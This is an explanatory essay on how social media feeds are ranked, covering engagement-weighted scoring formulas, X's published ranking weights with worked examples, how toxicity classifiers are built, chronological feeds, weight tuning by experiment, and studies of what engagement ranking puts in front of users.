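# Design choices in content ranking: engagement, public value and the definition of toxicity

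## How a ranked feed is built, and where value judgments enter

A social media feed is the list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. On the large platforms, software orders this list separately for each user. Engineers call such software a recommender system, and similar systems choose the films on a streaming service's front page and the products in an online shop. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, describes three stages in the development of feeds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the people they followed. Resharing then allowed posts to pass from one circle of followers to the next. In the third stage, of which TikTok is the purest example, the software picks posts by predicting what will interest the user, and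 whom the user follows matters much less.

Platforms rank mainly because there is too much to read. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. People start at the top and stop at some point, so the order largely determines what they see.

Engagement means recorded user behaviour towards a post, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Most platforms use engagement-based ranking, which means they order posts mainly by how much they expect the user to engage with each one. They have also added many other components, including scores for quality and harm.

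### One post's route to the screen

In an invented example, someone posts in a neighbourhood Facebook group that the council plans to close the library, and insults the councillor responsible. An hour later, another member of the group opens the app.

The platform first gathers candidates, the posts that this user could see. For the part of the feed that comes from a user's own connections, Meta, Facebook's owner, says it collects recent posts from friends, Pages the user follows and Groups the user has joined. It says it leaves out posts already flagged for breaking its rules, so some removal happens before any ranking. On YouTube almost any video is a possible candidate, so a fast first step cuts the pool to a few hundred, which takes far less computing than ranking them. Building the pool also involves deciding what counts as a separate item. Eckles (2021), an MIT researcher who had earlier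 worked at Facebook, points out in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, written testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, that a friend's comment on another friend's photo may enter the pool as an item of its own.

Models then estimate the probability that the user will take various actions on each candidate post, such as liking, sharing, commenting on or hiding it. Meta says that Facebook's feed uses over 100 such models, which draw on thousands of pieces of information about the user, the poster and the post. Most of the predictions raise a post's ranking, but predictions that the user will hide it, report it or react with anger lower it. According to Narayanan, nearly all the large platforms make these predictions by looking at how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Cunningham (2023), who has worked as an economist at the platforms, explains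 in *Ranking by Engagement* that the most useful evidence is often just the rate at which this user has engaged with posts of this kind and the rate at which other people have engaged with this one.

Engagement predictions are not very accurate for any one person. By Narayanan's figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, so a small change to a ranking system can be unnoticeable in a single feed and still shift what millions of people read.

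Other models, called classifiers, score the post itself for a category such as spam, nudity or toxicity (a label for harmful or uncivil speech). To build a toxicity classifier, developers start with a large set of posts that people called raters have read and marked as toxic or not toxic, following written labelling guidelines. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores come close to the raters' labels. The developers check the model on labelled posts that they kept out of the training. It can then score posts that no rater has seen, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. Cunningham accordingly defines a toxicity score as a prediction of whether a paid rater would call the item toxic. A high score for the library post would mean that it resembles posts that raters labelled toxic. The score does not measure whether the councillor, or anyone reading,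 comes to harm.

The platform now has to turn all this into one number. In the simplest version, which Eckles sets out, it multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Here P is a probability and w is a weight, which is negative for actions such as hiding. The code X publishes for its feed has this general form too. Suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 10 and a hide −20, and the library post is competing with a friend's holiday photo. The numbers are invented, and larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic easy.

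| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(hide) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library closure | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.36 |

The library post wins, though the user is three times as likely to like the photo.

Rules then change the order. Facebook avoids showing several posts in a row from the same Group or Page, and it adds recommended posts and advertisements near the end of the process. If a classifier's score passes a threshold, the platform may remove the post, hide it behind a warning, or demote it, which means showing it lower down or to fewer people. If the insult triggers a demotion that halves the library post's ranking score, the post drops to 0.20 and the photo moves above it.

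Demotion and removal are different operations. In *PILOT* (2025), a research system that lets people write rules for their own feeds, a filter can exclude every post that matches a condition, while a weight of +2 on posts that mention human–computer interaction moves those posts up and excludes nothing. The distinction is less clear on a commercial platform, because few people read a post that is far enough down the list. Narayanan similarly argues that content moderation and recommendation are hard to tell apart once a classifier's score for likely hate speech feeds into ranking.

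### Signals, objectives and goals

Arguments about feeds often confuse signals, objectives and goals. A signal is something the platform measures, such as a like, ten seconds of viewing, a survey answer or a classifier's score. The objective is the quantity the software totals for each post and uses to order the feed. The goal is the outcome the company wants, usually that users keep returning.

Companies cannot rank posts by their actual goal, because no one can observe how much a single post contributes to a user still opening the app next year. They need an objective that stands in for the goal. Engagement is a very practical one because, as Narayanan explains, feedback arrives for every post within moments. Cunningham argues that executives care most about retention (the rate at which users come back), which they track through counts such as daily active users, and that they would give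 up a good deal of engagement to increase it.

YouTube's history fits this reading. Until 2012 the company ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. It then changed the objective to expected watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the longer run. Facebook found a similar pattern when it tested notifications. Sending more raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

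It is less clear how far the companies act on such findings. Eckles told the senators that established platforms typically do not aim only for short-run engagement. But *Better Feeds* (2025), written by researchers and industry veterans for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, stresses that firms that depend on advertising reward product teams for increasing usage this week or this quarter. I think these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham also says that individual teams often receive short-term engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure, so a company can want retention while many of its staff work towards clicks. Much of this evidence is testimony from people who have worked in the industry, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

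The goal also affects how the formula's weights are set. Managers sometimes set them by judgment alone. More often, Eckles reports, they run A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of the ranking and compare the results on chosen measures, such as days of use, time spent, advertising revenue or survey answers. A company might look for the weights that produce the most "meaningful social interaction" while keeping revenue above some level. The test can find those weights, but someone still has to choose the measure and the revenue limit.

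Narayanan recounts an episode at Facebook that involved all three levels. The company surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a classifier on the answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be "bad for the world", so Facebook tried to demote such posts. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Facebook had added a new signal and changed the objective to include it, but it still used its old goal to decide how much the signal would count.

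### Five choices

Someone had to make five decisions before the library post could be placed in the feed. The rest of the subject is largely debate about those decisions.

1. The weights. If a comment counts for 5 instead of 10, the library post's score before any penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and the photo's only from 0.36 to 0.31, so the photo comes first. Nobody's behaviour has changed.
2. The signals beyond engagement. A platform can add non-engagement signals, meaning information that does not come from ordinary user behaviour, such as survey answers or quality ratings. A prediction that the user would call the post informative might lift news of a library closure. Without such a term, informing people earns a post nothing unless they also react to it.
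3. The definition of harm. An insult to an elected official may count as toxicity, or as the rough end of political speech.
4. The labelling guidelines. Raters need to know whether to judge the insult alone or the whole post, and what to do with sarcasm. Different instructions can produce different labels for the same examples, and so a different classifier.
5. The threshold and its penalty. If the post scores 0.7 for toxicity, a platform that acts at 0.6 will penalise it and one that acts at 0.8 will leave it alone. The platform must also decide whether the penalty is a lower place, a warning or removal.

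### Why newest-first is not neutral

Showing the newest posts first is also a ranking rule, and it favours some posters over others. A platform could use it to try to avoid most of these decisions, since it needs no predictions or weights. Some US state bills would require platforms to offer such a feed.

Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, give the simplest mathematical account. Suppose that a user looks at the top K places of a feed. Publisher j posts at an average rate Λⱼ, and all the publishers together post at a rate Λ. Every new post goes in at the top and pushes the others down one place, so each post spends the same average time in view, K/Λ. The average number of places that publisher j holds is its posting rate multiplied by that time:

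Nⱼ = Λⱼ × K / Λ

Each publisher's share of the visible feed equals its share of all posts, regardless of closeness, quality or interest. Consider a user who follows twenty friends, each of whom posts once a day, and one shop that posts twenty times a day. On average, the shop fills five of the top ten places and each friend fills 0.25. A given friend appears in the top ten on about 22% of visits. If the shop posts forty times a day instead, its average rises to 6.7 places and each friend's falls to 0.17.

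Real posting rates are at least this uneven. Hargreaves and colleagues followed thirty Facebook pages for about two months around the 2018 Italian election. A few pages posted thousands of times, but most posted only tens of times.

The model holds everyone's behaviour fixed, but Eckles doubts it would stay fixed if the ranking changed. Professional posters tailor what they publish to the current ranking and would adjust to the change. Readers would react too. Someone whose relative posts constantly about politics may see few of those posts in a ranked feed but all of them in a newest-first one. If that person unfollows the relative as a result, they will see fewer opposing views than they did in the ranked feed.

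Some direct evidence comes from a Facebook test that gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed. Eckles describes a preliminary analysis of it, found among the company's leaked documents. The users' exposure to spam and other probable junk rose sharply, and they hid many more posts. Eckles reports that time spent also rose, but Cunningham, discussing a 2018 Facebook experiment, reports that it fell by 3% after ten days and adds that the feed kept some of its ranking rules. One short test cannot show what would happen if everybody's feed changed. Still, the model would lead us to expect the increase in spam, and *Better Feeds* also concludes that chronological feeds reward spam-like posting.

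Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, treats the preference for recent posts as one of four design settings. The others are what intensity of use the feed encourages, how narrowly it targets individual interests, and how much unfamiliar material it introduces. A newest-first feed sets recency to its maximum, which works well for breaking news but poorly for finding a good post about art history from last month.

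*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a feed's order changes when users choose the values it is ranked by. A language model labelled posts in participants' own Twitter/X feeds for the values each post expressed, including achievement, caring and pleasure. Participants set a weight for each value, and the system re-ranked the posts accordingly. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau with the platform's engagement-driven order was 0.06, where 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one reverses the other and about 0 means they are unrelated.

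## The scoring formula: what each predicted action is worth

Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major social media platform had done this before. The code that Twitter released on 31 March did not include the weights, because engineers changed them so often that they kept them separately. After Twitter became X, the weights again came out later than the code. In May 2026 xAI, the AI company that publishes X's ranking code, described the formula in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) but gave no weights. X released them in August, along with much more of its code, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

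In compact form, the weighted sum from the library example is:

score = Σ wₐ × Pₐ

Here a stands for an action such as liking or reporting. xAI stresses that engineers no longer write rules for the prediction model about which features make a post relevant. But people at X still choose the weights, which are numbers in a configuration file.

### The published weights

These are the main weights from August 2026, as the marketing agency Foreground Digital copied them from X's code (*X published the real rules of reach*, 2026). Social Media Today, summarising a separate reading by Business Insider, gives the same values after rounding.

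| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Expand a photo, or open a video | 0.05 each |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
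| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report had about −369, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them would double every score and leave the order unchanged. In 2023 a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and by August 2026 it counted 10 times as much. Over the same period, the penalty for a predicted report fell from 738 times the weight of a like to 468 times, but rose from about 27 times the weight of a reply to about 47 times. The comparison is rough, since the models that estimate the probabilities also changed.

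The weights have kept changing since August. Peter Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports the values for early December 2026 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for a report was still −234. Both penalties have shrunk relative to the like since August. A predicted "not interested" outweighed 86 predicted likes then and outweighs 79 now, and a predicted report has fallen from 468 likes to about 331. Mick presents the "not interested" change as a tougher penalty, which it is compared with a week earlier.

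### A worked example

Suppose two posts compete for the same place in one person's feed, and only three predictions differ enough to matter. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are those of August 2026. Each cell shows the probability and the points it contributes.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.01 → 0.050 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.077 |
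| B | 0.04 → 0.020 | 0.04 → 0.200 | 0.0005 → −0.117 | 0.103 |

Post B ranks first. This viewer is less than half as likely to like it as to like post A, and five times as likely to report it, but the higher chance of a reply outweighs both differences.

If X doubled the report weight to −468, A would score 0.053 and B −0.014. A overtakes B once the report weight goes below −300. But looking at one weight in isolation can be misleading. Twitter's 2023 report weight was also below −300, yet B would have won by a wider margin under that year's formula, 0.376 to 0.148, because replies counted for much more.

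### What a report weight of −234 means

The formula uses the estimated chance that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many people misread this after the August release, when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains the mistake and notes that X's own code now carries a long comment about it. When somebody reports post B, X does not subtract 234 points from B's score. The report may still have indirect effects, for instance by changing what the model later predicts for similar viewers or by prompting a moderation system to act, but we cannot infer the size of those effects from the weight.

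The figure of 468 is correct as the number of expected likes needed to offset one expected report when X decides what to show. Suppose X shows a post to 10,000 people and predicts that each has a 0.0001 chance of reporting it. If the predictions are right on average, X should expect one report. The report term takes a total of 234 points off the post's scores across those viewers, and the post would need 468 more expected likes from them to make up the loss.

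The weight on reports is so large in large part because reports are far rarer than likes. In the example, B is five times as likely as A to be reported, but the difference in probability is only 0.0004. If a report had a weight of −0.5, the opposite of a like's 0.5, that difference would lower B's score relative to A's by 0.0002 and would almost never affect the order. With a weight of −234, it lowers B's relative score by 0.094.

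The same reasoning applies to copying a link. If people copied links one fortieth as often as they liked posts, a weight of 20 for copying and 0.5 for liking would give the two actions the same average influence. Foreground Digital reports that, according to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. So we can't tell from the weight of 20 alone how much X values private sharing.

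Common signals can matter a lot even with tiny weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that it takes 125 seconds of predicted viewing to match a guaranteed like. But likes are never guaranteed, and a 0.10 chance of one adds only 0.05 points, the same as 12.5 seconds of viewing. If two posts were otherwise equal and X expected post A to hold the viewer seven seconds longer than post B, A would rank first. These figures are approximate because X's system may rescale its viewing-time predictions before applying the weight.

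X's 2026 formula also differs from Twitter's 2023 formula by including predicted viewing time. Narayanan noted at the time that the 2023 formula did not appear to include predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a tweet. He thought this was good, because ranking by such behaviour spreads trashy material that people can't help looking at but would never choose to share.

### Adjustments after the sum

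X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates in the batch. xAI explains that this lets X store scores and reuse them. But it also means that a post's score can't reflect whether the feed already holds four posts by the same person. X handles such problems after scoring, in several steps that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes.

X first squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts keep their order among themselves but rank below all the others. Post B's score would fall in this band if X doubled the report weight.

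To give little-seen posts a chance, X can then lift one to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick reports that by December the follower limit was 50,000 and X promoted such posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

Next comes a discount for repeated authors. An author's best-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%. The two settings that Foreground Digital lists, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, reproduce these figures if the multiplier for an author's kth post is

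m(k) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(k−1)

The multiplier never falls below 0.25, so even a very prolific author's posts keep at least a quarter of their score. The discount applies only among posts that X is ranking at the same moment, so an author can avoid it by spacing posts out.

X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account they do follow. If post B came from an account the viewer doesn't follow, its score would fall from 0.103 to just over 0.077, almost level with A's. If it were also that account's second post in the batch, its score would fall to 0.048, well below A's.

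A selection step then weighs the scores of roughly the top 150 posts against their similarity to one another. X sets this balance at 0.65, on a scale from 0, where only variety would count, to 1, where only the scores would. Finally, separate visibility rules decide whether X may show each post at all.

In 2023, Twitter used a more controversial multiplier, which increased the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by a factor of between two and four. Narayanan warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. A higher score moves a tweet up the feed, but how many extra people see it depends on the competing tweets and on how the first viewers react. X's 0.75 discount could likewise reduce a post's audience by a quarter, by much more, or not at all.

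### When a reply is a complaint

X recently raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and author follow each other. The other weights don't change, so how much a post gains depends on the predicted probability that the viewer will reply. If the viewer and the author of post A had followed each other, the post's score would have risen from 0.077 to 0.227, well above B's.

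The press article *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described the change as a boost for replies in friends' comment sections. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced it slightly differently, as a boost to the visibility of a user's posts among mutual follows. He said that without it, friends had been appearing less often in people's replies. The two descriptions are consistent if friends reply more because they see more of the original posts.

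Zvi reports in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that accounts he follows made up 37% of the first 300 items in his feed after the change, up from 27% in an earlier count. This is limited evidence of the change's effect because it comes from one user with no comparison group, and other changes to the ranking could explain some of the rise.

People reply to posts they enjoy and to posts that infuriate them, and a general reply weight counts both. 404 Media complains that a user who argues under a politician's press release gives X a reason to show them more posts of that kind. A reply to a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation, which I think is the reason, and a good one, for treating friends' posts separately. This doesn't change the score for angry replies to strangers, which still earn a post 5 points per unit of probability.

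Facebook had faced the same ambiguity years earlier. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The details became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The 30 to 1 ratio between a significant comment and a like is close to Twitter's later ratio of 27 to 1 for replies.

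The emoji reactions included an angry face, which Facebook at first weighted the same as the others. Suppose one post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of an angry reaction, while another has a 0.12 chance of a like and no chance of an angry reaction. If a like is worth one point and an angry reaction five, the first post scores 0.15 and ranks above the second, which scores 0.12. If an angry reaction is worth zero, the first post's score drops to 0.05 and it ranks below the second.

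In the Washington Post, Merrill and Oremus used the same set of documents to trace how this weight changed. Facebook began valuing every emoji reaction at five likes in 2017, then cut the angry reaction to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. After the last cut, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active on Facebook as before. Staff had argued over the weight for years, partly because they feared that a cut would reduce engagement.

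### Tuning the weights by experiment

Facebook's case raises the question of how a company can find the right weights. If the goal is retention, the ideal weights would combine the predicted actions into the best possible estimate of how much seeing a post helps bring the user back. Cunningham calls this effect the post's retentiveness and shows in an appendix how to derive the weights from it.

Take two signals, x and y, scaled so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and call retentiveness r. If all three follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate of r, measured from its average, is

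E[r | x, y] = [(ρₓ − γρᵧ) × x + (ρᵧ − γρₓ) × y] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₓ and ρᵧ are the covariances of the two signals with retentiveness, and γ is the covariance between the two signals. Cunningham uses engagement and quality as the signals, but the formula applies equally to likes and replies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that likes have a covariance of 0.3 with retentiveness and replies 0.1. If likes and replies were unrelated, their weights would be 0.3 and 0.1. If their covariance with each other were 0.5, the like's weight would be 0.33 and the reply's would be −0.07. Posts that draw replies would still have above-average retentiveness, but only because they also tend to draw likes. Among posts with equal numbers of likes, those with more replies would have slightly lower retentiveness. A weight set this way measures what a signal adds to the other signals, so it can be negative even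 for an action that is positively correlated with the outcome the company wants.

Companies cannot observe retentiveness directly, so they infer it from A/B tests. If users return more often when the reply weight is slightly higher, the old weight was probably too low. Cunningham quotes YouTube's engineers, who in 2016 described their ranking objective as "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results". He notes that Netflix looked at cancellations as well as viewing.

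X seems to have adjusted its "not interested" penalty gradually in this way. By Mick's figures, the penalty went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two increases of exactly 10%. Increases of about 1.5% and 5% followed. Such round steps suggest that people at X are making trial changes and watching the results, but the figures don't show which results they watch.

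Retention is hard to use for this purpose because it changes so little. Cunningham reports that replacing an unranked feed with an engagement-ranked one typically raises daily users by 1% to 9% in the long run, and time spent by 10% to 99%. If changing the whole ranking system affects daily users that little, changing one weight by a tenth will usually have an effect too small to detect in a short test. This helps explain why teams fall back on measures that respond faster, such as time spent or the number of interactions.

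The choice of measure can decide how a test result is judged. In Facebook's 2018 test of a mostly unranked feed, time spent fell 3% after ten days, and meaningful social interactions fell about 20%. A team with a target for interactions would have considered the result much worse than a team with a target for time spent.

Ten days was also too short, because time spent was still falling when Facebook's staff wrote up that test. In a three-month experiment in 2020 with purely chronological feeds, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The two experiments differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to their length, but a team that stopped after ten days would probably have underestimated the effect.

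A comparison between two groups of users also misses effects on everyone else. When someone likes or comments on a post, part of the benefit goes to the post's author, who may well be in the other group or in neither. Cunningham says this is why platforms will generally accept a small measured loss of retention in exchange for more engagement.

Tests on the people who write posts have a related problem. *Producer Engagement* describes an experiment that gave some Twitter users a boost and followed them for two weeks. Boosted users spent more time on the platform than the control group, but the paper cautions against taking this comparison at face value in a two-sided market, where some users supply what others consume. Because a feed has limited room, boosted posts may push down the control group's posts. If the control group loses interest as a result, the difference between the groups will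 overstate what a boost for everyone would achieve.

Posters also change what they write once they learn what the ranking rewards, but a short test on a small group of readers gives them little reason to do so. X made its ranking unusually easy to learn from by publishing the weights. Within days of the August release, Social Media Today told its readers that the best way to reach more people on X was to optimise for re-sharing, and Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people forward.

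X has since begun to respond to posts designed to collect points. According to Mick, it added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and its ranking system began looking up these labels in early December. X describes the effect of the reply label as follows: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is in force and X gave post B the reply label, B would lose the 0.20 points it gets from predicted replies, and its score under the August weights would drop from 0.103 to −0.097.

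## What engagement-based ranking puts in front of people

Scoring formulas score a post by the reactions a platform expects it to get. This serves users well if they react to what they want to see. Economists call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want their revealed preferences. Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences.

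Critics claim that engagement-based ranking changes what users see, that users dislike the result, and that it changes users' political attitudes. These claims are often conflated. The evidence that it changes what users see is strong. The evidence that users dislike the result is fairly good for political posts but weak for posts in general. Whether it changes political attitudes is still disputed.

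### Does behaviour show what people want?

Some early recommender systems asked people for their opinions, as Netflix did with star ratings. But according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

Behaviour also requires people to give something up. Someone who watches baking videos for ten minutes can't spend that time on anything else, but they can tell a survey that they want more foreign news without giving up anything. Survey answers may predict behaviour badly, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Misleading a ranking system about your own tastes is harder, since you would have to sit through posts you don't want. Defenders of engagement ranking can also point to the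 experiments that Cunningham describes, in which people with engagement-ranked feeds kept coming back more than people with unranked ones. If they disliked what they saw, we would expect some of them to leave.

The main objection to engagement-based ranking is that people act on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. These users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment differs from what they would choose on reflection.

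A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. Someone opens an app to read news from friends, which is worth 5 points to them. After each post there is a probability p that they scroll on to another by impulse, and each extra post costs them 1 point in time they would rather have kept. On average they see p/(1 − p) extra posts, so

value of a visit = 5 − p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, they see two posts per visit and gain 4 points. If the platform makes the feed harder to put down and p rises to 0.8, they see five posts and gain 1 point. At 0.9 they see ten posts and lose 4 points, and a person who thought about it calmly would delete the app. Until then, the company's engagement figures would have kept improving. The 2022 model produces this pattern too, with engagement climbing steadily before users abruptly quit. But in other cases more engagement makes the model's users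 happier, depending on how the platform changes the content to increase engagement.

People also react to things that upset them. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if it makes people stay longer. A subscription platform has no such incentive, because users will pay less for a service that harms them. This holds only without network effects, which are the benefits people get from a service because others use it. Network effects also weaken the argument from retention, since someone may keep returning to a feed they dislike because their friends are there.

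*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a 2023 experiment that separated what people actually wanted from what they ideally wanted. Recommendations that followed people's actual preferences got more clicks, and people enjoyed the content more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This is hard to reconcile with the retention experiments, although what people say about their future use is a stated preference.

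### What users see

To find out what a ranking system adds, researchers have to separate its choices from the user's own. Emotional posts tend to get more engagement, but a feed may contain many of them simply because its owner follows emotional people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

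The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. The standard deviation measures how much tweets in the newest-first feed vary, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. These figures come from the participants' judgments, but Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

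*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses longer samples from the summer of 2023, with the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the newest-first feeds but only 11.3% in the ranked ones. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the newest-first posts and 27.3% of the ranked ones. The ranking favoured conservative posts, which made up 14.6% of the newest-first feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while the liberal share was 32.0% and 33.0%. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feeds. Ranked posts had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for newest-first posts.

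The political effect varies from person to person. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, an earlier study, found that the ranking boosted tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% for the 51 far-left participants who followed them. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking showed people less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports a three-month experiment from 2020, part of a project by Meta and outside academics on that year's US election, in which chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on the platform. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) says that users with a chronological Facebook feed saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources,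 but almost half as much uncivil content.

But Facebook's ranking was unusual during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed in that period to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

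Facebook's ordinary ranking probably did reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the original experiment reported. That experiment found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, and the fall applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less (0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The fall began almost six weeks into the three months, which would put the figure between 22% and 41%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

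Researchers also disagree about whether Facebook's ranking separates liberal and conservative audiences. Another paper from the election project tracked political news among 208 million US users. The stories people saw divided the two audiences more than the stories they could have seen, which the researchers attributed partly to Facebook's algorithm. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to the journal Science, replied that the evidence did not show that ranking increased segregation overall.

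### Why hostile posts do well

A ranking system based on engagement will promote hostile posts if people engage with them more, even if its formula has no term for hostility. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this by recruiting 742 people to install a browser extension. For about half of them, chosen at random, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. A classifier predicted what share of raters would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything with a predicted share above 0.3. This removed 7% of what the treated users would have seen and reduced the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

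Those users spent 1.3 minutes less per day on Facebook, a fall of about 9%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Some of the time shifted to other sites, where people spent 1.8 minutes more per day, mainly on social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter their own posts.

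Hiding any 7% of a feed might reduce engagement, because the ranking had picked those posts to be engaging. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues address this possibility in a second experiment, which showed posts to 4,120 survey participants. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, even though clicking earned them nothing. Curiosity seems to be at least part of the explanation.

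Toxicity may still have only a modest effect on ranking compared with the amount of activity. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) followed 10,000 posts on r/popular, a list of trending posts that Reddit shows to everyone in the same order. A post with twice as many comments had 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Doubling the proportion of comments that were toxic or that moderators had removed was associated with only 3% higher odds of staying in the top 50, and 17% higher odds of staying in the top ten. These are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a post near the top attracts more strangers.

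### Whether users dislike the result

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. On average, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm had chosen over those from the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred those from the newest-first feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The study therefore supports the claim that the ranking picks political posts people would rather not see, but not the broader claim that people dislike their ranked feeds.

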